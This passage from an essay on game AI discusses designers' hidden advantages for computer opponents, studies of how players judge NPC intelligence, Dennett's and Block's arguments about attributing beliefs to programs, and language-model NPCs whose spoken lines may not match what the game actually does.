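Dill says designers should cheat if and only if it improves the player's experience. He adds that the Warcraft trick works only while the player doesn't know about it, because "nobody likes being patronized," and that the internet has made players much harder to fool. A player who learns why the soldiers stopped coming can no longer take her narrow victory as proof that she defended well.

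Johnson's warning doesn't apply to every kind of unequal treatment. He says players never much minded that Civilization gives its computer opponents cheaper units and buildings at higher difficulty levels. The discounts are small, and players who look into them usually understand why they are needed. Players did resent spending many turns working toward a Wonder, a unique and expensive building, only for an opponent to suddenly receive it. Johnson contrasts racing games that secretly slow down the leading cars with Mario Kart, where everyone can see that drivers at the back get better items. He recommends openness to dispel suspicion, though he accepts that some hidden bonuses are still necessary.

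Designers can reply that players want to be fooled. Dill calls them willing participants, and PopMatters quotes the game programmer Richard Bull as saying that academics are wizards while he and his colleagues are "stage magicians." The comparison is useful but covers only part of what games do. People at a magic show have agreed to be deceived about how the tricks work, but not to have the magician use the same tricks against them in a card game. Many video games are both a show and a contest, which may be why players complained that Ellie's invisibility looked silly but that the alien's information was unfair.

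Players can agree to specific advantages for computer opponents when they know about them. Someone who chooses a hard difficulty level has asked for stronger opponents, even if she doesn't know how the game strengthens them. The zombie game Left 4 Dead told players that it had an AI Director. Švelch thinks this may have prevented the kind of confusion that Alien: Isolation caused, where players could feel that the developers had broken an unwritten contract. But he points out that disclosure can spoil a game's mystery.

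A player's agreement to a fiction also doesn't cover what a company says about its software outside the game. In a promotional video for Alien: Isolation, a designer said that the alien follows no set path and is "just reacting to the player's presence" and her choices. A buyer who had agreed to be frightened by a made-up monster could still reasonably take this to mean that the alien would have to find her by itself, and she couldn't have checked the claim before paying.

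## How accurately do players judge a character's intelligence?

Forum posts show the opinions of players who feel strongly enough to write. Game studios and researchers also ask other players about characters, in playtests and experiments, and have collected many ratings of how clever, human or enjoyable the characters seem. They have checked much less often whether players correctly understood how a character's program works or could predict what the character would do next.

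### Tougher enemies seem smarter

Butcher and Griesemer showed survey results from two playtests of Halo, one with weak enemies and one with tough enemies.

| Answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |

They summed this up on their slides as "Tougher = Smarter." The percentages for the weak enemies would exactly fit a group of 25 people, the low end of Bungie's usual group size, if two answered "very intelligent" and five "not intelligent." If the other group was about the same size, the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

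The cause is harder to determine because the slides don't list what Bungie changed between the versions. If the enemies only had more health, the same program looked smarter because they survived longer. Testers may not have been mistaken, since an enemy who dies in two seconds has no time to take cover or throw a grenade, and fighting tougher enemies would have shown them more of what the program could do.

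The tough enemies may also have behaved differently. In *don't stop to breathe* (2001), a forum post about Halo's difficulty settings, Butcher explained that harder settings made most attacks and maneuvers more likely but didn't unlock any special abilities. If the playtest versions differed in the same way, the testers were partly right that the tough enemies were doing cleverer things.

The answers about difficulty suggest another explanation. Almost everyone in the second group thought the difficulty was about right, and people who are enjoying a fight may rate everything in it more highly. The share who found the game too hard fell slightly, by the equivalent of about one person. Tougher enemies should have raised it, so Bungie may have improved other things as well.

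Bungie also learned that the same enemies could look smart or stupid to players depending on the distance of the fight and the layout of the level. According to *They're Random, Baby!*, enemies seemed oblivious to danger when players sniped at them from far away, and robotic and awkward when players fought them at very close range. The designers adjusted the weapons' ranges to keep players at the distance that best suited the program. They also preferred connected spaces to corridors, because enemies can get around the player in a connected space but have nothing intelligent to do in a corridor.

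### Soldiers who surrender and civilians who attack

*Breaking players' expectations* (Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray, 2025) tested how players judge characters whose behavior doesn't fit their looks. The characters came from Ubisoft's military shooter Ghost Recon Breakpoint. Some looked like soldiers and some like civilians, and each either attacked or surrendered. The researchers called attacking soldiers and surrendering civilians coherent, and the other two combinations incoherent.

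In the first experiment, 102 players (91 of them men) from Ubisoft's pool of research volunteers watched four silent videos online, one for each combination. In each, the main character walks down a corridor toward an NPC at the far end. After each video, the players rated the NPC on five items about intelligence and eight about believability. For some of these ratings, the table shows how much of the variation each difference between the videos explains.

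| Rating | Coherent or incoherent | Attacking or surrendering |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 24% | 1% |
| Coherent | 22% | 1% |
| Sensible | 11% | 3% |
| Understandable | 9% | No significant effect |
| Intelligent | 3% | No significant effect |
| Competent | 2% | 13% |
| Knowledgeable | 2% | 12% |

Poivet and colleagues report the last column as an interaction between appearance and coherence, but with these four videos, that interaction is the same as the difference between characters who attacked and characters who surrendered.

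The researchers conclude that incoherent characters seem less intelligent. These characters scored lower on all five intelligence items, but only slightly lower on "intelligent" itself. Attacking affected how competent or knowledgeable a character seemed much more than coherence did. Poivet's earlier work found that enemies who seem more aggressive get higher ratings for performance, so the attackers probably scored higher here too. If so, the result resembles Bungie's, since a character who shoots at the player seems more knowledgeable than one who kneels.

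The largest effects are the least surprising, since a viewer who sees a soldier surrender in a shooter will naturally say that this was hard to predict. Poivet and colleagues count predictability toward believability because they define a believable character as one that matches players' expectations. But surprising behavior might make a character seem more like it has a mind.

The second experiment gives some support for that. Volunteers from Ubisoft played two missions at the company's Paris office, each with ten NPCs, and were told to shoot only those they were sure were enemies. One group met only coherent characters. A second met the reverse, civilians who attacked and soldiers who surrendered. In the third, soldiers and civilians might each do either. All three groups then watched and rated the four videos.

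As before, players found incoherent characters less sensible and much less predictable. But they also rated these characters as more attention-grabbing and as having slightly more personality. Incoherence accounted for 8 percent of the variation in attention ratings and about 1 percent in personality ratings. The personality effect is so small that it could be a fluke, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

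The missions changed what players expected. Players saw a picture of a soldier and one of a civilian before, between and after the missions, and said whether they would shoot each one and how sure they were. The groups' answers didn't differ at first but did after one mission. Players in the second group became more willing to shoot civilians, and those in the third group ended up less certain than the others. So players could learn even a reversed rule from about ten encounters.

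Learning to expect attacks from civilians also affected how predictable players found the characters in the videos, but it made no significant difference to any of the five intelligence ratings.

The experiments have several weaknesses. The participants were mostly keen players, and those in the second experiment rated characters from a Ubisoft game at Ubisoft. Each combination had only one video, so a peculiarity of that video could be mistaken for an effect of coherence. The videos also gave no reason for the mismatch, and a reason might change how players judge it. In Red Dead Redemption 2, for example, a harmless-looking farmer may ask for help and then attack, and a player who falls for this might well call him cunning. Some of the behavioral evidence also doesn't support the researchers' account. They write that the second group learned to shoot enemies from farther away in the second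 mission while the third group didn't, but their own test found no significant difference between the groups in how much this distance changed.

### Strong opponents that don't seem strong

The Halo result might suggest that a program can look smarter just by playing better. In *What You See Is Not What You Get* (Wetzel and Anderson, 2017), a group of players faced two dozen computer opponents in a turn-based strategy game. The players ranked the opponents by difficulty, realism and fun, and described what they thought each one's strategy was.

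Players found opponents with complex programs no more difficult, realistic or fun than those with simple programs, even though the complex ones often scored higher. Bungie's testers could tell a tough enemy by how long it survived and how often it killed them. But in a strategy game, a player may lose because of a small mistake many turns earlier, and she can't easily tell whether her opponent exploited it or was lucky.

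The opponent that players found most realistic was arguably the least human-like, according to Wetzel and Anderson. It used a Monte Carlo method, which typically means that a program plays out many random continuations of the game and picks the move with the best average result. No person plays like that, but players see only the chosen moves, which may look like those of someone with a flexible plan.

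The rankings also show that players can find a character realistic without enjoying it more. No factor Wetzel and Anderson examined correlated highly with how much players enjoyed an opponent. These are one group's opinions of one game, but they are a reason not to treat enjoyment as evidence that an opponent seemed intelligent.

### An AI that wasn't there

Players may also believe a program has an ability because someone told them it does. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, asked 21 students to play Don't Starve, a survival game in which the player gathers food and materials and avoids monsters. Each student played twice for 20 minutes. The researchers said that in one session an adaptive AI would adjust the world to the student's skill. In fact there was no adaptive AI, and the game generated the world at random both times.

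The students were more absorbed in the game when they thought it had the AI, averaging 119.9 on an immersion questionnaire, compared with 111.9 when they thought it didn't. Their descriptions of what the AI had done contradicted one another. One wrote that it "put me into a safer environment," while another noticed "far more dangers." A third let a spider get away on the first night, met a group of three on the second, and concluded that the spiders had changed their tactics in response. Eleven students found the session with the supposed AI harder and ten found it easier, about the split one would expect from random maps.

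People who compare two sessions may look for differences because they expect some. In a second study, 40 new students therefore played only once, and the researchers told only half of them about the adaptive AI. The informed students again scored higher for immersion, at 124.2 against 116.0. They also gave an average rating of 3.2 out of 5 to the statement that the game changed when they did too well or too badly, compared with 1.9 in the other group.

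Even the students who had heard nothing about an AI saw some adaptation, perhaps because a hungry player who finds carrots is likely to remember them. On average, these students gave 3.05 out of 5 to the statement that the game generated things according to their character's needs.

The students in Foffano and Thue's Mario Kart study learned about a program that really was adjusting the game. Here the researchers knew that every report of adaptation was false, so the evidence of error is unusually clear. The informed students may have said partly what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That would explain their answers about adaptation better than their higher immersion scores, since the immersion questionnaire measured how involved they felt. The findings about enjoyment are less clear, because the text on the second study says the informed students enjoyed the game more but gives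 averages of 4.25 for them and 4.60 for the others.

Denisova and Cairns also report that students who already knew about adaptive AI were less suggestible. But only five students in the first study had never heard of it, too few to show much about novices.

### How players revise their ideas about an opponent

More time with a program might correct such mistakes. Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022), in *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, watched 20 students develop ideas about their AI opponent in iNNk, a drawing game. One player sketches a secret word, and a teammate tries to guess it before a neural network does. To win, they need drawings that a person understands but the network doesn't. The students, who knew little or nothing about AI, played three matches in pairs, talked aloud as they played, and explained after each match how they thought the network worked.

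Some pairs took their first idea from something they already knew about, such as databases, and refined it as they played. Others started from what happened in the game. Some built each new idea on earlier ones, while others dropped an idea and moved on. One pair first thought the network detected basic shapes. In the second match they tested whether it relied mainly on the center of the canvas, and they ended up believing it could predict drawings and learn their strategies.

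Villareale and colleagues describe the network in enough detail to check some of these ideas, though they didn't set out to compare how accurate the ideas were. Its developers had trained it on a public collection of human drawings. Two pairs worked out that it had learned from human drawings, and one student even guessed that they came from a similar game. Another pair won several rounds in a row with simple sketches and concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that the network must have learned from photorealistic images. The pair who thought the network was learning their strategies were probably wrong too, since the researchers mention no learning during play.

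The study's design probably made the students change their minds more often than they would have at home. To see more new ideas, the researchers asked each pair not to use a strategy in the next match if both members agreed that it worked. The study is therefore better evidence of how people revise their ideas than of how often they do.

Villareale and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gero and colleagues that did measure how accurately people understood a program, using a cooperative word-guessing game they played with it. Playing more games didn't make people's understanding more accurate, but people who won more often understood the program better. Winning may have taught them how it worked, or understanding it may have helped them win.

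### Bots that pass for people

Another way to judge a character is to ask whether a person is controlling it. This idea comes from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) traces the first version for video games to the 2K BotPrize, which Philip Hingston proposed in 2008. Judges in the contest had to tell people from bots in the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. In 2012, two bots won the prize after judges took them for human more often than they did the human players.

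A bot can do better than people on such a test because judges look for signs of a machine, and people sometimes show them too. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that human players vary so much, especially in skill, that judges struggle to decide what human play looks like. Judges often recognize a bot because it aims perfectly, reacts instantly or picks up items without looking at them. But without perfect aim, a bot may play too badly to be convincing.

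Passing for human is different from behaving intelligently. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that people often behave unintelligently, and that some intelligent behavior, such as solving a difficult sum instantly, is inhuman. A program can therefore pass for human by making mistakes, or fail to pass by performing too well.

Later researchers simplified the task by asking judges to consider only how a character moves. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), judges compared videos of characters finding their way through a game level, and they could distinguish human players from both of the study's AI agents. The researchers had trained those agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a numerical reward. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal quickly, so they had no reason to avoid bumping into walls or swinging the camera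 wildly.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) trained a new agent that could turn by smaller amounts and was penalized for sudden camera movements, hitting walls and moving too slowly. It took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, the same as the earlier agents, but judges could no longer reliably tell it from a human player.

Milani and colleagues counted this as passing because the judges did not do significantly better than chance, though a larger group of judges might have picked up a small difference. The judges were asked which video looked more like how people move in reality, rather than which character a person was controlling. Milani and colleagues chose this question because they wanted to make convincing characters without tricking players into thinking the characters were human.

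A program may find differences between bots and people that human judges miss. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell people from bots in Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a tactical war game. It scored 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. They didn't test whether human judges could do the same, but their result shows that bots can leave clear traces in records of play. A bot that judges fail to spot could therefore still behave differently from a person.

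Other recent work adds conversation. In *The Turing Game* (2025), Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues connect two people and a chatbot online. The people try to recognize each other, and the chatbot is designed to pass as human. *Digital Player* (2025) describes game agents based on language models that are meant to make excellent decisions and be hard to recognize as machines. These goals can conflict if the decisions are better than a person's.

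Wehbe (2017) used deception and interviews to study how players saw their teammates. Players couldn't always tell which teammates were human, but they cared whether they were, and some enjoyed the game more when they thought they were playing with people, even if they were wrong. Players also treated computer-controlled teammates as somewhat human but didn't give them equal rights.

### What will the character do next?

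None of these ratings shows whether players could predict a character's next action. The published Halo survey covers only how intelligent the enemies seemed and how hard the game was, and Bungie could only guess how many players understood the Grunts' panic.

Poivet and colleagues came closest to measuring how well players predict what characters will do. Their players rated how predictable characters were, but a person can call a character predictable and still be wrong about what it will do. The researchers also asked players whether they would shoot a soldier or a civilian. This question is more useful because the answers changed with what players had learned about who attacks. But it covers only one choice between two options, and the researchers didn't ask what a particular character would do next.

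A direct test would be easy to run. The researcher pauses the game, asks the player what the character is about to do, then resumes the game and counts the correct answers. Pausing at random moments can inflate the score. If a castle guard simply continues what he was doing after 16 of 20 random pauses, a player who always answers "he'll carry on" scores 80 percent without understanding anything about him. It would be better to pause when the guard is about to switch to another state, and to mix in some moments when he isn't.

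For example, the researcher could pause the game when the guard has searched behind the crates for almost ten seconds and found nobody. A new player might expect him to call for help or check the next room. By the fifth time, she knows he will go back to his route. Her predictions have improved, but she may well think he is less intelligent than she did at first. A playtest that measured only how smart he seemed would record the change as a failure, even though she now understands him better.

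## When does talk of beliefs and goals predict what a game character will do?

Reasoning about the castle guard's beliefs correctly predicted the start of his search, but not the end. By his fifth pause, a player who expects him to go back to his route is relying on what she has learned about when he gives up, and no longer on reasoning about what he believes.

The intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Game characters are a good test of it because somebody can inspect the program to see why a prediction succeeded or failed. This is hard with people and animals, because nobody can yet identify a belief by examining a brain.

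### Monsters that hit back and apes that can't swim

Pinchbeck (2008), in *Trigens Can't Swim*, argues that game characters often seem intelligent because a few simple cues, rather than a complex program, lead players to treat them as having beliefs and goals. The cues work best when a character does what players would expect from that kind of creature in that situation. Small failures can badly weaken the impression. In the shooter BlackSite, players were supposed to care about their squadmates' morale, but the squadmates sometimes stared past the player's left shoulder instead of making eye contact.

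His simplest example is Doom, a shooter from 1993. If a zombie accidentally shoots an imp, the imp throws a fireball back. Players see a hurt, furious creature, although one simple rule is enough to produce the behavior. Players who notice the pattern can lure different kinds of monsters in front of one another and let them fight.

Far Cry, a 2004 shooter set on tropical islands, has genetically engineered apes called Trigens. They drown in even fairly shallow water and normally stay out of it. Pinchbeck thinks players will naturally conclude that Trigens are afraid of water, since few players have ever seen a gorilla swim. But a player can trick a Trigen into jumping into the water by ducking as it leaps at her.

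The game's human mercenaries can swim, but they tend to stay in the water once they enter it. The player can lure in eight or ten of them with a few shots or thrown rocks. They tread water indefinitely, unable to use their weapons, and shout insults at an enemy they can't see while she kills them one by one. Pinchbeck blames a conflict between two behaviors. The mercenaries are in combat mode and still tracking where they last saw or heard her, but they have made themselves defenseless and do nothing about it.

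The same mercenaries chat when the player watches them through binoculars from a safe distance. One complains that he hates bugs. The conversation is only a recording, but it gives the men opinions and a shared past.

Pinchbeck's last example is the Steelheads, alien soldiers in Resistance: Fall of Man whose rifles shoot through walls. Their program is simpler than an ordinary soldier's because it can aim at the player's position without checking for a clear line of sight. They seem smarter to the player, though, because they appear to know where she is hiding.

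### Three conditions

Pinchbeck explains why players take the intentional stance, but a recording about bugs can prompt it as easily as a real change in behavior. We can test whether the stance is justified by checking a statement about a character's beliefs or goals against three conditions.

**Talk of beliefs and goals must let an observer predict more than they could without it.** In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) uses the lectern in a lecture hall as an example that fails this test. Someone could claim that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everybody already knew that, and the person making the claim chose the belief and desire to fit.

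**Talk of beliefs and goals predicts what a character will do when it holds in situations the designers did not stage.** A script can make a companion gasp at a cliff edge, and a player who says "she's afraid of heights" will correctly predict her behavior at that cliff. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, writes that one successful prediction counts for very little. An observer must be able to make any number of new predictions on the spot and find most of them correct. In games, players create new situations by doing things nobody planned for.

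Words like "belief" and "fear" help predict what a character will do when the states they name change behavior in the way the words imply. A belief can be false, and it changes with new evidence. An enemy who believes the player is behind a wall should keep acting on that belief if she leaves unseen, and stop if he sees her go. Fear should make a creature keep its distance even when that means giving up something it wants. Checking whether a state works this way requires reading the program or running experiments that distinguish between possible states.

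Pinchbeck quotes no code from these games, so what follows about their internal states is partly inferred from how the characters behave.

A player who assumes only that Doom's imp wants to hit back at the zombie can predict where its next fireball will go, which she couldn't have worked out from the fact that imps attack her. She can also use this assumption to start fights that the designers never arranged. Some part of the program has to make the zombie the imp's target, and that is roughly what "wants to hit back" implies. Calling the imp furious claims more, since fury lasts for a while and makes a creature reckless. Pinchbeck shows how little code that would take by inventing a rule that makes a wounded character move faster, shoot more often and aim worse, but he doesn't describe Doom's imp as doing any of this.

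Saying that the Trigen is afraid of water adds little to what the player can already see, which is that it stays out of the water. It also gives a wrong prediction, because an ape that was afraid of water should hesitate to leap toward it, and the Trigen doesn't. One mistimed leap wouldn't rule out fear, since frightened animals also make mistakes in a fight. But if each new Trigen falls for the same trick, the better explanation is the one in Pinchbeck's title, that Trigens can't swim.

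On land, it is useful to say that the mercenaries know the player is near and want to kill her, because this predicts that they will hunt for her and run to an alarm box to call for help. In the water, they still seem to know she is near, since they keep tracking her last known position. But saying that they want to kill her no longer predicts what they do, because anyone who wanted to kill her, or even to survive, would get out.

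The Steelhead is harder to judge. If the player crawls unseen from the left end of a wall to the right, the Elite in Halo 2 still acts as if she were on the left. The Steelhead, as Pinchbeck describes it, would aim at the right end. "It knows where I am" predicts its shots very well, but the player can't make it lose track of her or be mistaken.

| What the player says | Predicts more? | Holds in unstaged situations? | Does a matching state drive the behavior? |
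|---|---|---|---|
| "The imp wants to hit back" | Yes | Yes | Yes, its target |
| "The imp is furious" | Not beyond the fireball | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| "The Trigen is afraid of water" | Barely | No | Probably not |
| "The mercenaries want to kill me" | Yes, on land | Not in water | Partly |
| "He hates bugs" | No | No | No |
| "The Steelhead knows where I am" | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it can't be wrong |
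| "The Elite thinks I'm still on the left" | Yes | Yes | Yes, a stored position |

The scores depend more on how much the player claims than on how complex the program is. The imp passes with a single rule, as long as the player claims only that it wants to hit back.

### What players learn by playing on

Players can revise their first impression of a character as they play. Wardrip-Fruin distinguished three effects, each named after a program, that depend on how a program's surface relates to its inner workings. The effects differ in how much players can learn by continuing to play.

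In the Eliza effect, a simple program looks complex. The chatbot Eliza ranked keywords and answered the highest-ranking one in each sentence. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody," the program ignored "everybody" and might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. This could seem perceptive, but people who kept typing soon got replies that revealed how simple the program was. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.1*, points out that the only way to keep up such an illusion is to severely limit what people can do. Far Cry's mercenaries similarly seem like soldiers only until someone throws a rock from across the water.

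In the Tale-Spin effect, a complex program looks simple. Tale-Spin's readers saw only that a bird lied, so its decision might as well have been random. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.4*, adds that continuing to play doesn't help, because users can only choose from menus. A program can therefore contain states much like beliefs and goals that its audience can't use to predict what the characters will do.

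In the SimCity effect, named after the 1989 game about building and running a city, players learn how the program works by playing. They start with ordinary ideas about cities, as Eliza's users started with ideas about therapists, but what they see on the screen corresponds to things in the program. A player who wonders why a district is emptying can look at maps of crime, pollution and traffic, build another road, and see what happens. Will Wright, the game's designer, said that players' first idea of the system may be wrong but must be good enough for them to start learning. The program needn't be complex, and Wardrip-Fruin also counts the simple tennis game Pong as an example.

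Wright later did the same with characters. In The Sims, a row of meters shows the selected character's eight needs, such as hunger, energy and fun. The statement "She's hungry" meets all three conditions. It predicts that she will head for food if left to herself, and the prediction holds even in player-built houses the designers have never seen. It also refers to a number in the program that drops over time, rises when she eats, and affects what she does next. It would be false only if the player meant that the character feels hungry.

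In a comment on Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.3*, the game designer Richard Evans wrote that the designers of an unannounced game disagreed about whether showing players more would spoil the illusion. Some argued that the more a game shows, the less players will read into its characters. Evans thought that players read more into a character only once they understand most of why it acts as it does. Mateas, by contrast, thought Pac-Man's ghosts seemed to have an inner life partly because players couldn't agree on what they were doing. Neither of them tested this. Evans seems to be right at least sometimes, because a player can know exactly why Doom's imp throws its fireball and still enjoy calling it angry.

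### If a belief predicts well, is it real?

Dennett argues that if an observer can reliably predict a system's behavior in large numbers of cases by attributing beliefs and goals to it, the system really is a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one.

One objection is that an observer who knows more may not need to mention beliefs at all. A programmer who has the castle guard's five rules can predict what he will do without supposing that he thinks anything. It would be strange if the guard had beliefs from the player's point of view but not from the programmer's.

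Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do by calculating the motion of every particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But if they saw only this, they would miss that countless other ways of placing the order would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not the Martians care about it. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

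Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than spelling everything out. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, except that a few dots are the wrong color. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending a description of the stripes and a list of the exceptions takes fewer. If nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots. With enough errors, the list becomes so long that the description saves nothing, and the picture no longer has a real pattern by Dennett's definition.

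Predicting behavior from beliefs and goals can take far less calculation than tracing the mechanism behind it. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule, somebody could in principle build a chess-playing machine out of roughly ten trillion cells. An observer could predict what it does by calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move.

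By this standard, the guard's beliefs are also a real pattern. A log of his position 60 times a second for ten minutes would have 36,000 entries. Most of them follow from the description "He walks his round, goes to look when he thinks he has heard someone, and attacks intruders he sees." But the table of his five rules is about as short, and it also covers the entries this description misses, such as those for his stroll back to work after a gunfight.

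Dennett accepts that two patterns can be real at once. He imagines two people betting on the next dot, one using a simple pattern that is often wrong and the other a complicated pattern that is wrong less often. Both can get rich. Similarly, a player who hasn't seen the guard's rules has good reason to predict his actions from the beliefs she attributes to him. This helps her much less than it would help someone watching the chess machine, and hardly at all once she has learned the rules. So the intentional stance is justified even for something as simple as the guard, but mainly as a way to start predicting him before she knows the rules.

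The guard's simplicity also limits what his beliefs could be about. Dennett makes this point about a thermostat, which has no concept of heat and could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. The guard's table of rules is nearly as flexible. If a programmer replaced shooting with taking orders, the same five rules could run a waiter who walks around the tables, comes when he hears a noise and serves any customer he sees. The guard is hostile only because the animation shows him firing a gun. Dennett thinks that as a system gains senses and ways to act, it suits fewer other roles, and it makes more sense to say exactly what its beliefs are about.

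Dennett's account of beliefs and desires doesn't require matching states inside the agent. He considers it beyond doubt that people's behavior shows a pattern of beliefs and desires. He treats the claim that a similar pattern in their brains produces it as a separate one, and thought some version of it would probably prove correct, but not that it had to. In games, it is worth checking the two claims separately because the first can be true when the second is false, as when F.E.A.R.'s soldiers seemed to flank on purpose without having that goal.

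### A machine with every answer stored

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that behavior alone can never show that a system is intelligent. He imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation lasting up to an hour. A large team of programmers has written out every such conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each reply. Its answers are as sensible as a person's, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

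Nobody could build it. Block supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He also denies that his argument would make every computer unintelligent. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its answers would be its own.

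Dennett answers that storing solutions in advance is often the intelligent thing to do. A navigator, for example, takes a book of calculated tables to sea. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake at night preparing witty replies for every occasion, his reputation would suffer considerably, but the wit would still be his. So if a machine turned out to be looking up its answers, some intelligence would still be at work, though it might not be the machine's. Dennett adds that he isn't interested in machines that are merely logically possible, and that in the real world only a thinking agent could pass such a test.

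*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disagrees with him about the evidence, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence.

The dispute bears on game characters because writers and actors prepare their lines in advance. The mercenary who hates bugs is like a tiny version of Block's machine, and both philosophers would presumably credit his complaint to the writer. But a game can store only a limited number of responses, and players often reach the end of them, as they do when the mercenaries get into the water. Putting a game character in situations its designers didn't plan for is therefore a fairly good substitute for reading its code. The same test would not work on Block's machine, because it would never run out of responses within the hour.

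An article in The Philosophers' Magazine makes a similar comparison with animals. A bee responds to each movement of a person's hand, while a game character wakes up in the same way no matter who comes in or what they are doing. Such repetition is one way players recognize characters controlled by a program. But the article's conclusion that players can always tell these characters from ones controlled by people is too strong, since two bots passed for human in the 2012 BotPrize.

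"It wants to win" predicts the play of KataGo, a superhuman Go program, well in ordinary games, but not when its opponent uses a trick that Tony Wang and colleagues discovered. The game designer Frank Lantz, a mediocre amateur at Go, says he could beat KataGo with this trick. The program didn't change its approach after losing, and Lantz expected its developers to fix the problem.

### What if players are only pretending?

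Perhaps players don't mean it literally when they say a character believes or wants something. The philosopher Kendall Walton explained fiction as make-believe that uses real things as props. Children in the woods might agree that tree stumps count as bears. If a stump is hidden in a thicket, then in their game there is a bear in the thicket, even if nobody has noticed it. Statements within a make-believe can therefore be true or false, and the children can be wrong about them without believing that stumps are animals.

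On this view, the recording makes it true in Far Cry's story that the mercenary hates bugs. A player who says so isn't claiming anything about the program, just as someone who says that Hamlet hates his uncle isn't claiming anything about the actor. It doesn't matter that her statement failed all three conditions, since she didn't mean it as a prediction.

Lantz says that asking whether Bowser, the villain of Super Mario, is playing the game is "like asking if Hamlet is acting." Bowser is part of the game's rules. Lantz then imagines that Emperor Mengsk, the villain in the story of the strategy game StarCraft 2, runs on the same code as the medium-difficulty opponent that players can choose from a menu. Many people would say that the menu opponent is playing StarCraft and Mengsk isn't, although the two would behave identically. Mengsk may have ambitions in the story that the menu opponent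 lacks, but any statement about beliefs that describes what the program has stored is equally true of both.

Players act on what they say about a character's beliefs, so make-believe can't fully account for it. Someone watching Hamlet can't act on what he believes, but a player who says "he thinks I'm still on the left" and crawls to the right is relying on how the program works. If the program uses her real position, the enemy will be waiting for her, even if in the story he has lost her. Her statement is both part of the make-believe and a prediction, so it can be true in the story but wrong about what the enemy will do.

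Within the story, "it knows where I am" may be true of an Elite that has just seen the player, a Steelhead with its rifle, and the creature in Alien: Isolation after the Director has passed on the player's rough location. But it predicts something different in each case. The player can make the Elite lose track of her by moving unseen, but she can't make the Steelhead lose track of her at all. The alien's knowledge lasts until it has searched the area, after which the Director may send it another tip. Calling the alien telepathic makes the tips part of the story, but it doesn't tell a player whether hiding will work.

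A player can say "it knows where I am" as make-believe, without deciding whether a program can really know anything. She still needs to find out whether the character can lose track of her. She can test this by crawling to the other end of the wall she is hiding behind and watching where it aims next.

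## When a language model speaks, do its words match what the system does?

Some recent games let a player ask a guard whether he has lost track of her. His replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The guard can answer any question in fluent sentences, but whether his answers match what he does depends on how the developers have connected the model to the rest of the game.

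### Facts in, actions out

Each time the player says something, the game sends the language model a text that describes the guard's personality, gives some facts about the current situation, repeats the conversation so far and lists the actions he can take. This text is the model's only information about what is happening in the castle. The model returns a line for the guard to speak and sometimes one of the listed actions. The game plays the line and uses ordinary code to carry out any action.

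Suppose the castle guard's developers add a model of this kind, and the player talks to him disguised as a cook. The text says that he is tired and bad-tempered, that he is on patrol, and that he has heard nothing unusual. His permitted actions are walking to a named place, unlocking a door and raising the alarm. He might say any of these things:

| The guard's line | What is true in the game |
|---|---|
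| "All right, I'll go and check the well." | He walks to the well |
| "I'll let you into the kitchen." | The game rejects the action because he doesn't have that key |
| "I'll meet you at the north gate at dusk." | The game has no action for keeping an appointment, so he stays on patrol |
| "Another cook came past with a sack this morning." | There was no other cook |

Only the first line correctly tells the player what he will do. The others sound just as natural because the model has learned from many texts in which people make appointments and mention what they saw that morning. It can write an appointment equally well whether or not the game has code for appointments, so the player won't know this one is false until nobody comes to the gate at dusk.

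Microsoft Research's *Players, creators, and AI collaborate to build and expand rich game narratives* describes a text game in which the language model GPT-4 first classifies what the player types as speech or action. The game's own code handles actions, while a second copy of GPT-4 responds to speech. When a player asks to see the menu, for example, the character Chef Maria says "Of course!" and describes her Italian-American dishes. If the player asked Maria to reserve a table and GPT-4 classified the request as speech, Maria could agree just as warmly without the game reserving anything.

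F.E.A.R.'s soldiers also called for reinforcements that didn't exist, but Monolith wrote that line and knew what the game would do after it. A studio can check a few hundred recorded lines against its code, but it can't do that for lines a model writes during play.

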